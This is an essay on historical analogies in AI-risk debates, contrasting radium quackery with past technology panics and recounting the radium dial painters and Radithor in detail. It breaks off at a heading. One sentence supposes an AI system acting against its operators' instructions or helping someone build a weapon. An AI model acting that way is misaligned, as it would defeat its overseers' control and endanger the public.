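# Radium, Technology Panics and Other Historical Analogies in Debates about AI Risk

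## How an argument from a past technology works

People who disagree about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from the history of other technologies. Some compare AI with radium or asbestos, which companies sold for years before the damage to workers and customers became clear. Others compare the present fear of AI with earlier fears of trains, electricity or overpopulation, and expect it to fade in the same way. Both groups reason by analogy, applying the lesson of a past technology with a known outcome (the source case) to AI, whose outcome nobody knows yet (the target case).

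The blog post *The new Artificial Intelligence* compares AI with Radithor, a drinkable radium product sold as a cure for everything from impotence to a cold. Its writer credits radiation medicine with saving their life and thinks AI could become a comparable advance, but objects to enthusiasts who treat AI as a cure-all and refuse to hear anything else. The Substack essay *Computational Quackery* is harsher. It accepts that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) have some safe and profitable uses, but likens their "blanket rollout" across work and private life to the radioactive quackery of a century ago.

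Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, argued the other way on the DealBook Summit panel *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). She said talk of an AI apocalypse did not worry her because people had at some point thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, Schlott (2026) draws similar comfort from history in general, as a record of technology improving lives.

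### Likeness and cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of all such arguments. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or a similar feature Q*. In the radium argument, S is radium water, the known similarities are novelty, poor understanding and extravagant marketing, and Q is that buyers came to harm. In Guo's argument, the known similarity is that a new technology frightened people, and Q is that the feared harm did not happen. Neither conclusion follows with certainty. Good and bad analogies share this form, so a reader needs something else to tell them apart.

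A stock example comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble Earth. Applied to Mars, the argument looks like this:

| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| | has a moon | has moons |
| | turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| | obeys the law of gravity | obeys the law of gravity |
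| Conclusion carried over | supports life | may support life |

Reid thought the conclusion "not unreasonable" and claimed only some probability for it. He warned that people tend to see more likeness between things than there is, and that nobody should rely on analogy where more direct evidence is available. His example was the anatomists of antiquity, who got human anatomy wrong because they dissected animals more often than people.

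The two-column layout comes from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, who used it in 1966 to separate two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations run across the table and link similar features of the two cases, such as Earth's moon and the moons of Mars. Vertical relations run down a column and link features of a single case, and Hesse thought they should be causal. Any connection between Earth having a moon and supporting life would be a vertical relation. Reid's table lists many horizontal likenesses but almost no vertical relations, so a reader has to guess which of the listed features, if any, life depends on.

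Hesse also used terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy lists the known similarities between source and target, and the negative analogy lists the known differences. The neutral analogy lists features of the source that the target may or may not share. The conclusion is always about one of these uncertain features, since otherwise there would be no need to argue for it. A fair version of the radium comparison would fill in all three lists. AI and radium water have both had some extravagant promoters, but radium water is a radioactive substance and AI is software. Nobody yet knows whether AI does slow, hidden damage to its users, so that question belongs to the neutral analogy.

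An analogy between radium and AI can hold even though radium is a metal and AI is software. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A difference matters when it involves the cause of the outcome. In Hesse's formulation, an analogy fails when an essential property of the source turns out to be missing from the target. Her example was the old comparison of heat with a fluid, which failed when physicists learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

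Counting similarities does not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes that biologists found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might raise hopes of simple life on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold makes life less likely, so the argument for life is weaker for Mars today.

Hesse's demand for a known causal link is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He predicted that pointed metal rods, which attract the fluid, would also attract lightning, and he called for an experiment to test this. He had no causal account connecting the twelve properties with attraction to points, only the fact that they occurred together in the fluid, but his argument was still good.

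The philosopher Paul Bartha addressed such cases in 2010. He starts from the vertical relations and sets two conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the source case. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. The connection can be a strong correlation rather than a causal link, but arguments from past technologies nearly always concern causes. For these arguments, the first condition requires that the features AI shares with the older technology be the ones that produced the outcome in the earlier case.

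The test gives different results for two parts of the radium water argument. Radiation inside the body injured the drinkers, and AI has no counterpart to that. But when radium water was on the market, sellers could promise almost anything, few people checked, and the harm took years to appear. AI may well share some of these features. An argument based on them is respectable, but its conclusion is about how a harmful product can reach many people before anyone stops it. It leaves open whether AI is a harmful product.

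Guo's argument does worse on the same test. Some Victorian doctors thought that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad. They were wrong because train travel does not have that effect. The passengers' fear did not make trains safe, so the one feature that trains and AI share in her argument did not produce the outcome. Her premise is also historically doubtful. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular dread of apocalypse in the decades when trains and electric light spread, only a worry among intellectuals that the coal would run out. Guo could repair the argument by making it about people instead of trains. If people fear nearly every new machine, their fear is poor evidence of danger. But one or two examples cannot establish that statistical claim.

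John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a better form. Each refinement of the rules, including Bartha's, still leaves some step to intuition. On his view, a fact about the things compared justifies an inference by analogy, and we judge the inference by investigating that fact. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and inferred that they were mountaintops, as on Earth at sunrise. The resemblance to Earth was only a convenient way to explain the inference, which worked because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on the moon as it does elsewhere. Galileo could also have used the example of a head turning in lantern light, where the tip of the nose catches the light first. Inferences of the same form led to the false conclusions that lines on Mars were canals and that an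 ether carries light waves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's advice is little help when the common fact is itself unclear, as it was for Reid's planets. It is also unclear in most comparisons between AI and an older technology. The advice still seems right, but it exposes a problem with arguing from history. If researchers establish that AI systems do a certain kind of harm, the comparison with radium is no longer needed. The analogy therefore matters most when direct evidence is missing, which is also when it is hardest to check.

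How much an analogy has to prove depends on what it is used to argue. Calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves a closer look, and many analogies in science are meant to show only the latter. Someone who cites radium to ask for more safety testing only has to show that the risk deserves a closer look. Citing trains to argue that there is nothing to test for requires showing that harm is unlikely, which a single past case can hardly do. If the person citing radium asks for something more burdensome, such as a ban, they also have to say how likely the harm is.

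### Four kinds of source case

Past technologies can be sorted by whether people feared them at the time and whether they proved harmful, which gives four kinds of source case. Some fears were unfounded. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine old scares, including the bicycle, which in the 1890s supposedly gave its riders a disfiguring "bicycle face". Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* recalls complaints that the telegraph delivered news too fast for the truth, but it also cites the atomic bomb, whose dangers were real enough to call for treaties and safeguards. Radium water was dangerous, but its buyers did not see the danger. The fourth kind, technologies that were neither feared nor harmful, hardly ever comes up in argument because nothing happened. One example is the character recognition that helped sort mail in the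 1980s, which *The new Artificial Intelligence* mentions as a forerunner of today's AI.

| | Turned out safe enough | Turned out seriously harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Widely judged safe at the time | Character recognition for sorting mail | Radium water (a missed danger) |
| Widely judged dangerous at the time | The bicycle (a false alarm) | The atomic bomb |

A false alarm is a warning of serious harm from something that proved safe enough. A technology panic is a false alarm that is widespread and out of proportion to the harm. A missed danger is serious harm from something that people had widely judged safe.

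Lists of technology panics often include radium, but it does not belong there because the public was enthusiastic about it. Promoters pitched radium as a miracle cure for everything from pimples to cancer, in the words of a History Channel article that *Computational Quackery* quotes, and customers bought it. Calling this a panic reverses the lesson, because it treats a case where people worried too little as one where they worried too much.

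The table simplifies the history in a few ways. A technology can belong in different cells for different kinds of harm. Trains, for example, did not drive passengers mad, but they did crash. "Widely judged safe" also hides disagreement, since some people may have known better, and who knew what is a large part of radium's history. The choice of cell can also depend on when the technology is judged. When the latency (the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm) is long, a dangerous product looks safe for years, so a writer in radium's early boom would have put radium in the top left cell in good faith.

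AI cannot yet be placed in a cell. Someone who argues from radium or bicycles is in effect predicting which cell it will end up in, and because every cell contains past technologies, a single example cannot settle whether the prediction is right. Counting the technologies in each cell would be more informative, but that requires deciding which past cases to group with AI, and people disagree about that too.

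### What a technology can do and what harm it may cause

Arguments about AI mix two kinds of claim that an analogy may support separately. Capability claims concern what a technology can do, and hazard claims concern the harm it may cause. The capability claims on radium water's label were false, but the drink was dangerous whether or not it cured anything. The atomic bomb's hazard was its capability, so a bomb that did not work would have threatened nobody.

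Physicists have also found that they can accept part of an analogy without accepting all of it. Norton describes how they compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid and then tested the comparison. It reproduced the limit beyond which heavy nuclei split, but described the energy levels of intact nuclei poorly.

*The new Artificial Intelligence* uses the radium comparison mostly to argue that AI does not do many of the things people say it does. This supports the worry that people will rely on AI for work it does badly. It does not support the fear that AI might overpower humanity, which is more like the case of the bomb because the hazard depends on AI being able to do a great deal. If anything, a writer who uses radium water to show that AI is oversold has given a reason to fear that outcome less. A different writer might use radium only to show that an industry can overlook a slow harm,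 which implies nothing about how capable AI is or will become.

Arguments from past panics, by contrast, usually grant the capability and deny the hazard. Dossier accepts that AI will take some jobs, but answers that the sewing machine led to a garment industry employing far more seamstresses and that the number of bank tellers rose for decades after the cash machine arrived. If both examples are sound and AI resembles them in the respects that mattered, they would support the claim that job losses will be bearable. They would have no bearing on whether an AI system might act against its operators' instructions or help someone build a weapon, because neither machine could do anything of the kind.

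## Radium dial painting: who knew what, and when

The best-documented victims of radium are the young women who painted luminous numbers on watches and clocks. Thousands of other Americans took radium from doctors or drank it as a tonic, but researchers never obtained the records of the doctors in private practice. Dial companies kept staff lists, and former painters could often name the women beside them in old photographs. In *Radium in Humans*, a review of the American research, Rowland (1994) therefore considers the dial painters the only exposed group suitable for a statistical study. Robert Rowland, a biophysicist, was the first director of the centre at Argonne National Laboratory that ran the largest of the American studies.

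### How the paint worked and what it did inside the body

Luminous paint contained a little radium, zinc sulfide and an adhesive. Radium gives off alpha particles, and zinc sulfide flashes when one hits it. With enough radium in the mixture, the flashes blend into a steady glow. Sabin von Sochocky, who had trained in medicine and physics in Europe, developed an American version in 1913. Two years later he helped found the company that became the U.S. Radium Corporation, which ran a large plant in Orange, New Jersey, and prospered on wartime orders.

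In 1919 the company began adding a cheaper form of radium, radium-228 or "mesothorium", to the usual radium-226. Radium-228 has a half-life of under six years, compared with 1,600 years for radium-226. Keane, Holtzman and Rundo analysed 45 surviving samples of the company's paint for *Prevalence of Technical Mesothorium in Self-Luminous Compounds*. Citing that work, *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the paint from 1919 to 1925 had on average about eight times as much radioactivity from radium-228 as from radium-226.

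Painters traced thin numerals with a camel-hair brush whose hairs kept spreading. Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studied the painters for decades, explained that they found cloth and fingers too harsh for shaping the brush and got the best point by drawing it between their lips. *Radium Girls*, published by ORAU, a university consortium that runs a museum of radiation, quotes his explanation and adds that some plants taught the method. Instructors sometimes swallowed paint to convince painters that it was harmless. At Orange, the company handed out cloths in 1919, then took them away because they wasted paint.

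Grace Fryer, who started at Orange in 1917, later testified that she pointed her brush with her lips about six times for every dial. HistoryNet, a history magazine site, gives an average of 250 dials a day, which would come to 1,500 times a day. Painters who used water-based paint pointed their brushes more often, because water separates the hairs and is less unpleasant in the mouth than oil varnish. Varnish-based paint was easier to apply with a glass rod or a metal pen, and Martinez and colleagues think this is probably why European painters did not suffer the same illness.

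The body treats radium much like calcium, which belongs to the same chemical family. About a fifth of the radium in swallowed paint passes from the gut into the blood. Most of that soon leaves the body, but some settles on the surface of bones, and part of this gets locked into the mineral until the bone renews itself. An adult's skeleton typically holds 20 to 40% of an injected dose after a day and 2 to 4% after a year. Growing bone keeps more, and 37.5% of the workers Martinez and colleagues are now studying were teenagers when they started.

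Alpha particles from outside the body do little harm because they cannot get through the dead outer layer of the skin, but living bone has no such protection from radium inside it. An alpha particle released there deposits all its energy in the cells within a few hundredths of a millimetre, and any radium-226 that remains keeps releasing more for the rest of the person's life. Rowland and his co-workers examined thin slices of bone from heavily exposed people and found mineral plugging up to a quarter of the tiny canals that carry blood vessels. Bone dies when it loses its blood supply, and in the jaw, where bacteria can get in around the teeth, the result was an infection that would not heal. Radium-226 also decays into radon, a gas that collects in the sinuses and in the air pockets behind the ear and can cause cancer there.

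Nobody knows exactly how much paint a worker swallowed. Frederick Flinn, an industrial toxicologist at Columbia University, had painters at a factory where brushes were wiped on cloths save their cloths for a week. From these he estimated that a painter who pointed the brush with the lips could swallow 500 milligrams of paint a day. Figures for the paint's strength differ, so that amount contained either 2.5 microcuries of radium or 13 to 17. (A microcurie is the radioactivity of a millionth of a gram of radium-226.) The lowest intake at which researchers have found a bone cancer corresponds to about 500 microcuries swallowed. At 500 milligrams of paint a day, a painter would reach that in 200 working days by the lower figure and in less than two months by the higher ones.

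### The record from 1896 to 1941

Some people at U.S. Radium knew that radium could cause injury. *Radium Girls* (Lewis, 2026) recounts that the company's chemists used lead screens, masks and tongs. The company also sent doctors literature on radium's "injurious effects", but the painters got neither the equipment nor the literature. This may be because early burns had taught scientists to fear strong sources close to the skin, while a painter's dish held very little radium. That reasoning did not account for the harm a small amount could do after years in the bones. The precautions may not have been enough even for the laboratory staff, since four of the 18 dead Orange workers on a list published in 1931 were chemists with anaemia.

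The table sets out who knew what at each stage. Its entries come from Rowland except where it names another source.

| Date | Finding or warning | Who knew of it | What the company said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896–1904 | X-rays burn researchers and patients; Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally loses an arm and dies (HistoryNet) | Readers of the scientific literature | Did not yet exist |
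| From 1906 | Scientists and doctors describe the hazards of working with radium (HistoryNet) | Scientists and doctors | Later printed its own section on "Radium Dangers" |
| 1918 | Von Sochocky tells a painter that putting the brush in her mouth will make her sick (Martinez and colleagues) | The painter, who recalled it years later | Let lip-pointing continue |
| January 1923 | Martin Szamatolski, a consulting chemist, suspects radium in writing (Martinez and colleagues) | New Jersey Department of Labor, his client | No known response |
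| Early 1924 | A dental firm reports suspected phosphorus poisoning among the painters | The company | Sterilised the brushes and, by its own account, forbade lip-pointing |
| 1924 | The dentist Theodor Blum publishes a case of "radium jaw" | Dentists | Had already called in Harvard investigators |
| June 1924 | The Harvard team reports that radium looks suspicious | The company | Opposed publication |
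| By April 1925 | An altered version of the Harvard report clears the plant (Lewis) | New Jersey Department of Labor | Presented the painters as healthy |
| 1925 | Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician, and Harrison Martland, a pathologist, blame radioactive paint | Doctors and the public | Hired Flinn |
| 1926 | Flinn finds no industrial hazard | Doctors | Cited his work as the most thorough study |
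| 1928 | Flinn accepts that radioactive material is the cause | Doctors | Settled with five women and denied liability |
| 1929 | A federal survey counts 23 deaths and 19 living victims | The public | Had already closed the Orange dial plant |
| 1931 | Martland reports bone cancer in five of 18 dead Orange workers | Doctors | No known response |
| 1941 | A national committee limits radium in the body to 0.1 microcuries | The whole industry | Subject to the new standard |

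The Harvard team consisted of the physiologist Cecil Drinker, his wife and colleague Katherine Drinker, and W. B. Castle. They found radioactive dust on the painters' faces, hands, dresses and corsets, and abnormal blood in practically every employee. The company's president acknowledged the warning in a June 1928 letter to New York City's health commissioner. He wrote that Drinker, unable to find any other direct cause, had reported four years earlier that "radium looked suspicious".

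Arthur Roeder, who ran the company when Drinker submitted his report, threatened to sue if Drinker published it. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, Drinker reluctantly agreed to hold it back. His colleague Alice Hamilton, an authority on industrial disease, then learned through a contact in the National Consumers League that the state labour department had a copy with a different conclusion, that "every girl is in perfect condition". Hamilton wrote to Katherine Drinker in April 1925 to ask whether Roeder could have issued a forged report in Katherine's name. She added, in a passage quoted on the environmental history page *Radium girls*, that Roeder was telling everyone the Drinkers had cleared him. The Drinkers and Castle published their real findings later that year. Cecil Drinker is also open to criticism, since he had kept quiet for most of a year about a hazard he had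 found himself.

U.S. Radium meanwhile turned to Flinn (spelled Flynn in some accounts). He examined Fryer in 1925, when her teeth had been falling out for about three years and her jaw was decaying, and said her health was "as good as my own". Flinn had no licence to practise medicine and was working for the company. According to Lewis, a colleague who attended the examination and agreed with him was a vice-president of U.S. Radium. In 1926 Flinn published his conclusion that dial painting posed no industrial hazard, although he noted that five Orange painters had died of causes nobody could determine.

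A painter from the Waterbury Clock Company in Connecticut changed Flinn's mind. She had tripped and broken her thigh bone without falling, and he measured about 100 microcuries of radium in her body. After she died in 1927, he wrote that radium was at least partly to blame, and the next year he called radioactive material the root of the trouble. Flinn did publish against his client's interest, but only after Martland had been making the case for more than two years.

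Martland was the chief medical examiner of Essex County, which includes Orange. Unlike earlier investigators, he could detect radioactivity in living people. He and his co-workers, who by then included von Sochocky, detected gamma rays from painters' bodies and radon in their breath. They also laid bone samples on dental X-ray film, which the radiation darkened. After these findings, the company could no longer plausibly attribute all the women's illnesses to phosphorus, bad teeth or the syphilis it accused them of having.

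Martland was right about the cause but less reliable on the details. He thought that radium collected mainly in the spleen, bones, marrow and liver, and that the jaw rotted because specks of paint stimulated bacteria in the mouth. When he presented his work in New York in October 1925, Flinn objected from the audience that in his own work he had found the radioactivity chiefly in the hard part of the bone, not in the marrow, which was closer to the truth.

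### The lawsuits in New Jersey and Illinois

Fryer decided to sue in 1925 and needed two years to find a lawyer who would take the case. In May 1927 she and four other former painters (Edna Hussman, Albina Larice, Quinta McDonald and Katherine Schaub) sued for $250,000 each. Hearings began in January 1928. In April the judge adjourned the case until September because several company witnesses would be spending the summer in Europe. All five women were visibly ill, and the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the delay in the *New York World*.

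The company settled in early June. It paid each woman $10,000 and agreed to cover her medical and legal costs and pay her $600 a year for life. Later that month, its president insisted that the company had admitted nothing by settling. He thought it had a "perfect defense", partly because the time limit for claims had run out. He also said the company had hired many people unfit for other work as a kindness, and complained that the public now blamed radium for all their ailments.

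Lewis writes that the women hardly collected their annuities. This is true of McDonald, who died in 1929, and largely true of Fryer and Schaub, who died in 1933, but Hussman lived until 1939 and Larice until 1946. HistoryNet says the case set a legal precedent for workers' right to sue. That also seems too strong, because an out-of-court settlement does not bind later courts. The case's influence came more from publicity. U.S. Radium had closed its dial plant in Orange by 1926 because newspaper stories had made it hard to find staff.

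The Radium Dial Company ran a large studio in Ottawa, Illinois. In 1925, one of the company's officers told a federal investigator that it had employed about 1,000 young women since 1917 and that it was practically impossible to stop them from pointing their brushes with their mouths. The studio was then producing about 4,300 dials a day.

Former Ottawa painters sued in the late 1930s. The best-known claimant, Catherine Donohue, died in July 1938, at 35. The company denied liability and appealed repeatedly, and Lewis dates the women's final victory to 1939, after an attempt to take the case to the U.S. Supreme Court failed. Doctors had been publishing on radium poisoning for more than a decade before Donohue sued, so the Ottawa case shows that scientific agreement about a cause did not quickly bring compensation.

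### How many people radium harmed

Researchers estimated how much radium a painter had swallowed years earlier by measuring how much remained in the body. Evans and the physician Joseph Aub added the radon that a person breathed out to the radon that decayed inside the body, which they detected by its gamma rays. Later laboratories used more sensitive crystal detectors in shielded rooms. To calculate the original amount from what remained, researchers also needed to know how fast the body loses radium.

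That information came from a disturbing source. Around 1930 doctors at Elgin State Hospital in Illinois had injected 32 psychiatric patients with known quantities of radium. Researchers from Argonne measured 19 of them again in the 1950s. They found that the fraction R remaining after t days roughly followed

R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

After 25 years, or about 9,130 days, R is around 0.0047, so a woman with half a microcurie left in her body then would have absorbed about 106 microcuries into her blood.

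Researchers later discovered that people with small amounts of radium lost it faster than this formula predicts, and Rowland recalculated the intakes for all the American cases, as he explains in *Dose-Response Relationships for Female Radium Dial Workers*. An old estimate of 10 microcuries became about 24, and one of 50 became about 85, while estimates near 100 hardly changed. The new figures made low intakes look less dangerous, because people had stayed free of radium cancers after absorbing more radium than previously estimated.

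Rowland's totals cover everyone known to have had radium in their bodies, including patients, chemists and tonic drinkers. He counts each microcurie of radium-228 as 2.5 microcuries of radium-226, because radium-228 causes more bone cancer. ATSDR, the federal agency for toxic substances, cites the same ratio.

| Group | People | Bone cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, intake into the blood below the lowest cancer case (100 microcuries) | 2,101 | 0 |
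| Measured, intake at or above that case | 282 | 64 |
| Exposed but never measured | 4,292 | 21 |
| Total | 6,675 | 85 |

Almost a quarter of the people in the second row developed bone cancer. Dial workers accounted for 64 of the 85 cases. By coincidence, 64 is also the number of cases among measured people. Another 24 dial workers had cancers of the sinuses or of the air pockets behind the ear. All of these dial workers were women.

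The rate in the high-intake group may be inflated, because researchers were more likely to learn of people who fell ill. Evans tried to deal with this in 1974 by separating out the cases he judged suitable for statistics. Among people whose bones had received more than 1,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), he found 19 tumours in 67 suitable cases and 24 in 35 unsuitable ones. Even the suitable cases had a tumour rate of 28%, against none in 503 people with lower doses.

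The zero in the first row is reassuring, but it does not prove that the risk was nil. A common rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of people, gives about 1 in 700 as the highest average rate reasonably compatible with no cases. Many of the 2,101 people had taken in very little radium, so the result is weaker evidence about the risk from intakes just under 100 microcuries.

Scientists argued for years about how the likelihood or severity of harm changes with dose. Evans thought tumours took longer to appear at lower doses, so that below a "practical threshold" the wait exceeded a human lifetime. Others drew a straight line down to zero dose, which implies some risk from any amount. Goss calculated in 1970 that one such line predicted 3.4 tumours among 406 people with low doses, none of whom had any. If the line was right, the chance of seeing no tumours was 3.1%, which he did not think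 was small enough to reject it. Evans responded to a different straight-line model by calculating that the chance of so bad a fit was less than 1 in 200 million.

The case with the lowest intake seems to support Evans. A woman who began painting in 1918 was diagnosed in 1981, the longest delay on record. But when Rowland plotted all the bone cancers, he found no support for the threshold idea. He thought the risk rose with roughly the square or cube of the intake. If it rises with the square, a tenth of the intake carries a hundredth of the risk. That risk would be very hard to detect in a few thousand people, but it is not zero.

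Federal investigators estimated in 1929 that fewer than 2,000 people had ever worked as dial painters in the United States, and Evans later put the number employed in the lip-pointing years at 2,000 or more. These estimates do not support Lewis's claim that radium poisoning probably killed thousands of former employees, because it would have had to kill nearly all the dial painters.

Death records support the same conclusion. In a group of 1,301 women who had entered the industry before 1930, 85 had died by the end of 1989 of the cancers that radium is known to cause. Another 724 had died of other causes, compared with an expected 755. The women in this group lost an average of 1.8 years of life. Among 1,242 women hired between 1930 and 1949, 350 had died, compared with an expected 343, and none had a known radium cancer.

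These comparisons leave out some of the worst cases, the women who died of anaemia or infection too soon after leaving work to be included. The federal survey of 1929 counted 15 dead painters, most of whom probably died of these causes. Breast cancer was more common than expected at some plants but not at others, and researchers could not clearly tie it to radium. Adding the early deaths to the known cancers gives a documented toll of roughly a hundred dial workers. Some victims surely went unrecorded, so the true figure could be a few hundred.

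Rowland errs a little in the other direction when he calls it remarkable how few people suffered serious damage. That is true of the whole group of people who took in radium, but only because it includes thousands with low intakes. The prospects were much worse for a woman who shaped her brush with her lips for a year or two around 1920.

The count of deaths is still not final. Fry calls the research an "epidemiological classic" in *Studies of U.S. Radium Dial Workers* (1998), yet the government ended the Argonne programme in 1993, when more than 1,000 of the people whose radium had been measured were still alive. Martinez and colleagues have since begun tracing when and how 3,276 painters and dial handlers hired before 1950 died. Estimates of radium intake exist for 1,558 of them. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (2025) covers the use of old records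 from a national tissue and records archive to improve the dose estimates.

### Ignorance, latency and concealment

Painters at Orange were swallowing radium by 1917, and most American plants did not stop lip-pointing until about 1925 or 1926. Part of the delay came from ignorance. The known injuries were mostly burns from strong sources outside the body, and doctors were injecting radium as a treatment. Frederick Proescher, who directed a radium producer's research laboratory, reported in 1913 and 1914 that patients tolerated doses of up to 1,000 microcuries well. Rowland estimates that a woman given an injection of that size had a 30 to 50% chance of developing a cancer caused by radium. Some of the people promoting radium took it themselves, which suggests they believed what they said.

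Animal tests might not have helped either. Evans found in the 1940s that rats needed about 150 times as much radium per unit of body weight as people to develop the same chronic symptoms. Even after doctors suspected the paint, they disagreed about which ingredient was responsible. Hoffman blamed mesothorium because all the sick women he knew of had worked for U.S. Radium, which used it. Manufacturers dropped mesothorium as a result, but the radium-226 that remained could also cause cancer.

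The harm went unrecognised for longer because illness took years to develop. Jaw disease and anaemia mostly appeared five to ten years after a painter started work, bone cancers after five to 63 years, and the earliest head cancer after 19. Many women had left the job by the time they had symptoms. Fryer was working in a bank when her teeth began to fall out, and the dentists and doctors she consulted had never seen such decay. Even a completely honest company would probably not have seen a pattern before about 1922. The delay also protected the company in court, because the time limit for a claim could pass before a worker knew she was ill.

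Concealment explains a good deal of the delay after June 1924, but much less of the delay before it. From that month, U.S. Radium had a report from its own investigators pointing to radium as the cause of the painters' illnesses. The company threatened legal action, gave the state a misleading version of the report and turned to a more agreeable expert. The earlier years are harder to classify. Von Sochocky's warning to one painter in 1918 suggests that he suspected something, but there is no sign that the company investigated and then hid the answer. The people involved had reason to investigate but also an interest in not doing so, and they seem to have failed to find out.

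The later delay probably did little harm at Orange, where only a handful of painters remained by 1923 or 1924. It mattered more in Illinois and Connecticut, where studios were still hiring. Of the 24 dial workers in Rowland's lists who developed head cancers, ten had started in 1923 or later, around or after the time Szamatolski first wrote down his suspicion. Stopping them from pointing brushes with their lips would probably have saved most of them. Once the industry gave up the practice, painters took in much less radium, and Rowland found no radium cancer in anyone who began dial work after 1925.

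## Radium tonics and the checking of product claims

The dial painters swallowed radium at work, but other Americans bought it as a medicine. Its sellers could cite a real medical use. Radiation kills living cells, so doctors could treat some tumours by placing a strong radium source against them. The dissertation *Substance of the sun* describes physicians slowly limiting radium therapy to cancer while the press promoted radium as a cure for everything, including wife-beating. By the early 1930s, hospitals used radium as part of standard cancer treatment.

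A treatment that works by killing cells gives no reason to expect small daily doses to help healthy people. The case for radium drinks came partly from health spas. In *What Were They Drinking?*, from the US government's measurement institute (NIST), Michael Epstein, who led a modern study of one radium device, explains that people knew spring water was radioactive, thought it did them good and decided to make their own. Sellers then extended the idea to other products. *Radium Historical Items Catalog*, a list of surviving products from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), includes radium soap, bread, face cream and suppositories.

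### How the industry built a market

Maria Rentetzi, a historian of science and technology, attributes much of radium's popularity to the companies that mined and refined it. *The Radium Industry in the United States* (2022), a chapter of her book *Seduced by Radium*, describes the Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, which Joseph Flannery founded in 1911. European states controlled radium and reserved it for laboratories and physicians. Many American doctors and scientists wanted a similar monopoly because they feared losing their supply for cancer treatment, but Standard Chemical and other companies defeated the proposal.

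Producing a gram of radium took about 500 tons of American ore and 500 tons of chemicals. By 1914 Standard Chemical had invested $135,000 in a product that, according to Rentetzi, did not yet have a market. The company set out to create a market by replacing popular talk of radium as a magical element with talk of science and medicine. It paid Bertram Boltwood, a radiochemist at Yale, $2,500 a year to advise on refining. Boltwood resigned after the company pressed him for his European colleagues' commercial secrets and used his name to promote non-medical products, the first of which were radium fertilisers.

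Standard Chemical also published a journal called *Radium*. Its editors were the company's research director, Charles Viol, and a company physician, William Cameron, who ran a free radium clinic in Pittsburgh. According to ORAU's *Standard Radium Solution for Drinking (ca. 1915-1925)*, the journal carried articles on subjects such as injecting radium salts for high blood pressure. In 1928, the physicist Elizabeth Hughes testified for the New Jersey dial painters, as Coursey (2022) describes in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*. When U.S. Radium's lawyer tested her knowledge of papers from the journal by Viol and Frederick Proescher, she pointed out that the journal belonged to the company that employed them.

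This evidence supports Rentetzi's view that commerce and science had become hard to separate, but it does not show that the people at Standard Chemical were lying. Flannery kept coolers of radium water on his desk for visitors. Arthur Miller, who had worked for the company, wrote in the 1960s that he shuddered to think how many gallons it had sold.

### Radithor

William Bailey exploited a reputation that others had built. He had dropped out of Harvard and falsely claimed a doctorate from Vienna. ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)* recounts that he once took orders for about 1,500 cars when his factory was an abandoned sawmill with one box of tools, and that a court sentenced him to 30 days in prison for it. In 1918 he was in court again, over a supposed cure for impotence.

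From 1925 to about 1930 Bailey sold Radithor, distilled water with at least one microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228 in every half-ounce bottle. *Radithor and the era of mild radium therapy* (Macklis, 1990) puts sales at more than 400,000 bottles worldwide. He charged a dollar a bottle, a markup of around 400%, and eventually claimed that radium helped with more than 150 ailments. He also promised $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle contained less radium than he stated. Nobody ever did, but his other guarantee, that Radithor was "harmless in every respect", was false.

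Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh steel executive and former amateur golf champion, hurt his arm in 1927, and a physician, C. C. Moyar, recommended Radithor. Byers felt invigorated at first, and he gave cases of the tonic to business colleagues and fed it to his racehorses. He stopped taking it in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out. By the time a lawyer for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interviewed him, surgeons had removed most of both jaws. He died in 1932, aged 51.

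*Substance of the sun* puts the number of bottles Byers drank at over 1,000, while ORAU's account puts it at three a day for two years, or about 2,200. With Rowland's weighting for radium-228, each bottle held the equivalent of 3.5 microcuries of radium-226. If a fifth of the radium reached his blood, as with swallowed paint, Byers would have absorbed between 700 and 1,500 microcuries. The lowest intake linked to a bone cancer is 100 microcuries. At that rate of absorption, a customer who drank one bottle a day would have reached 100 microcuries in about five months.

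The same arithmetic limits the number of victims. If each bottle held only the guaranteed amount, 400,000 bottles could have brought at most about 2,800 people to that level. The actual number was probably far lower, because heavy drinkers like Byers drank many more bottles than it took to reach it. Even so, Radithor is one of the few radioactive quack cures that ORAU considers unambiguously linked to a death.

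Moyar denied that radium had killed Byers. In Time magazine's report on the case, he said he had taken as much radium water himself and was healthy at 51. Radium's harm takes years to appear, so his good health proved very little. Bailey said in his defence that he sold Radithor on doctors' prescriptions.

### The Revigator

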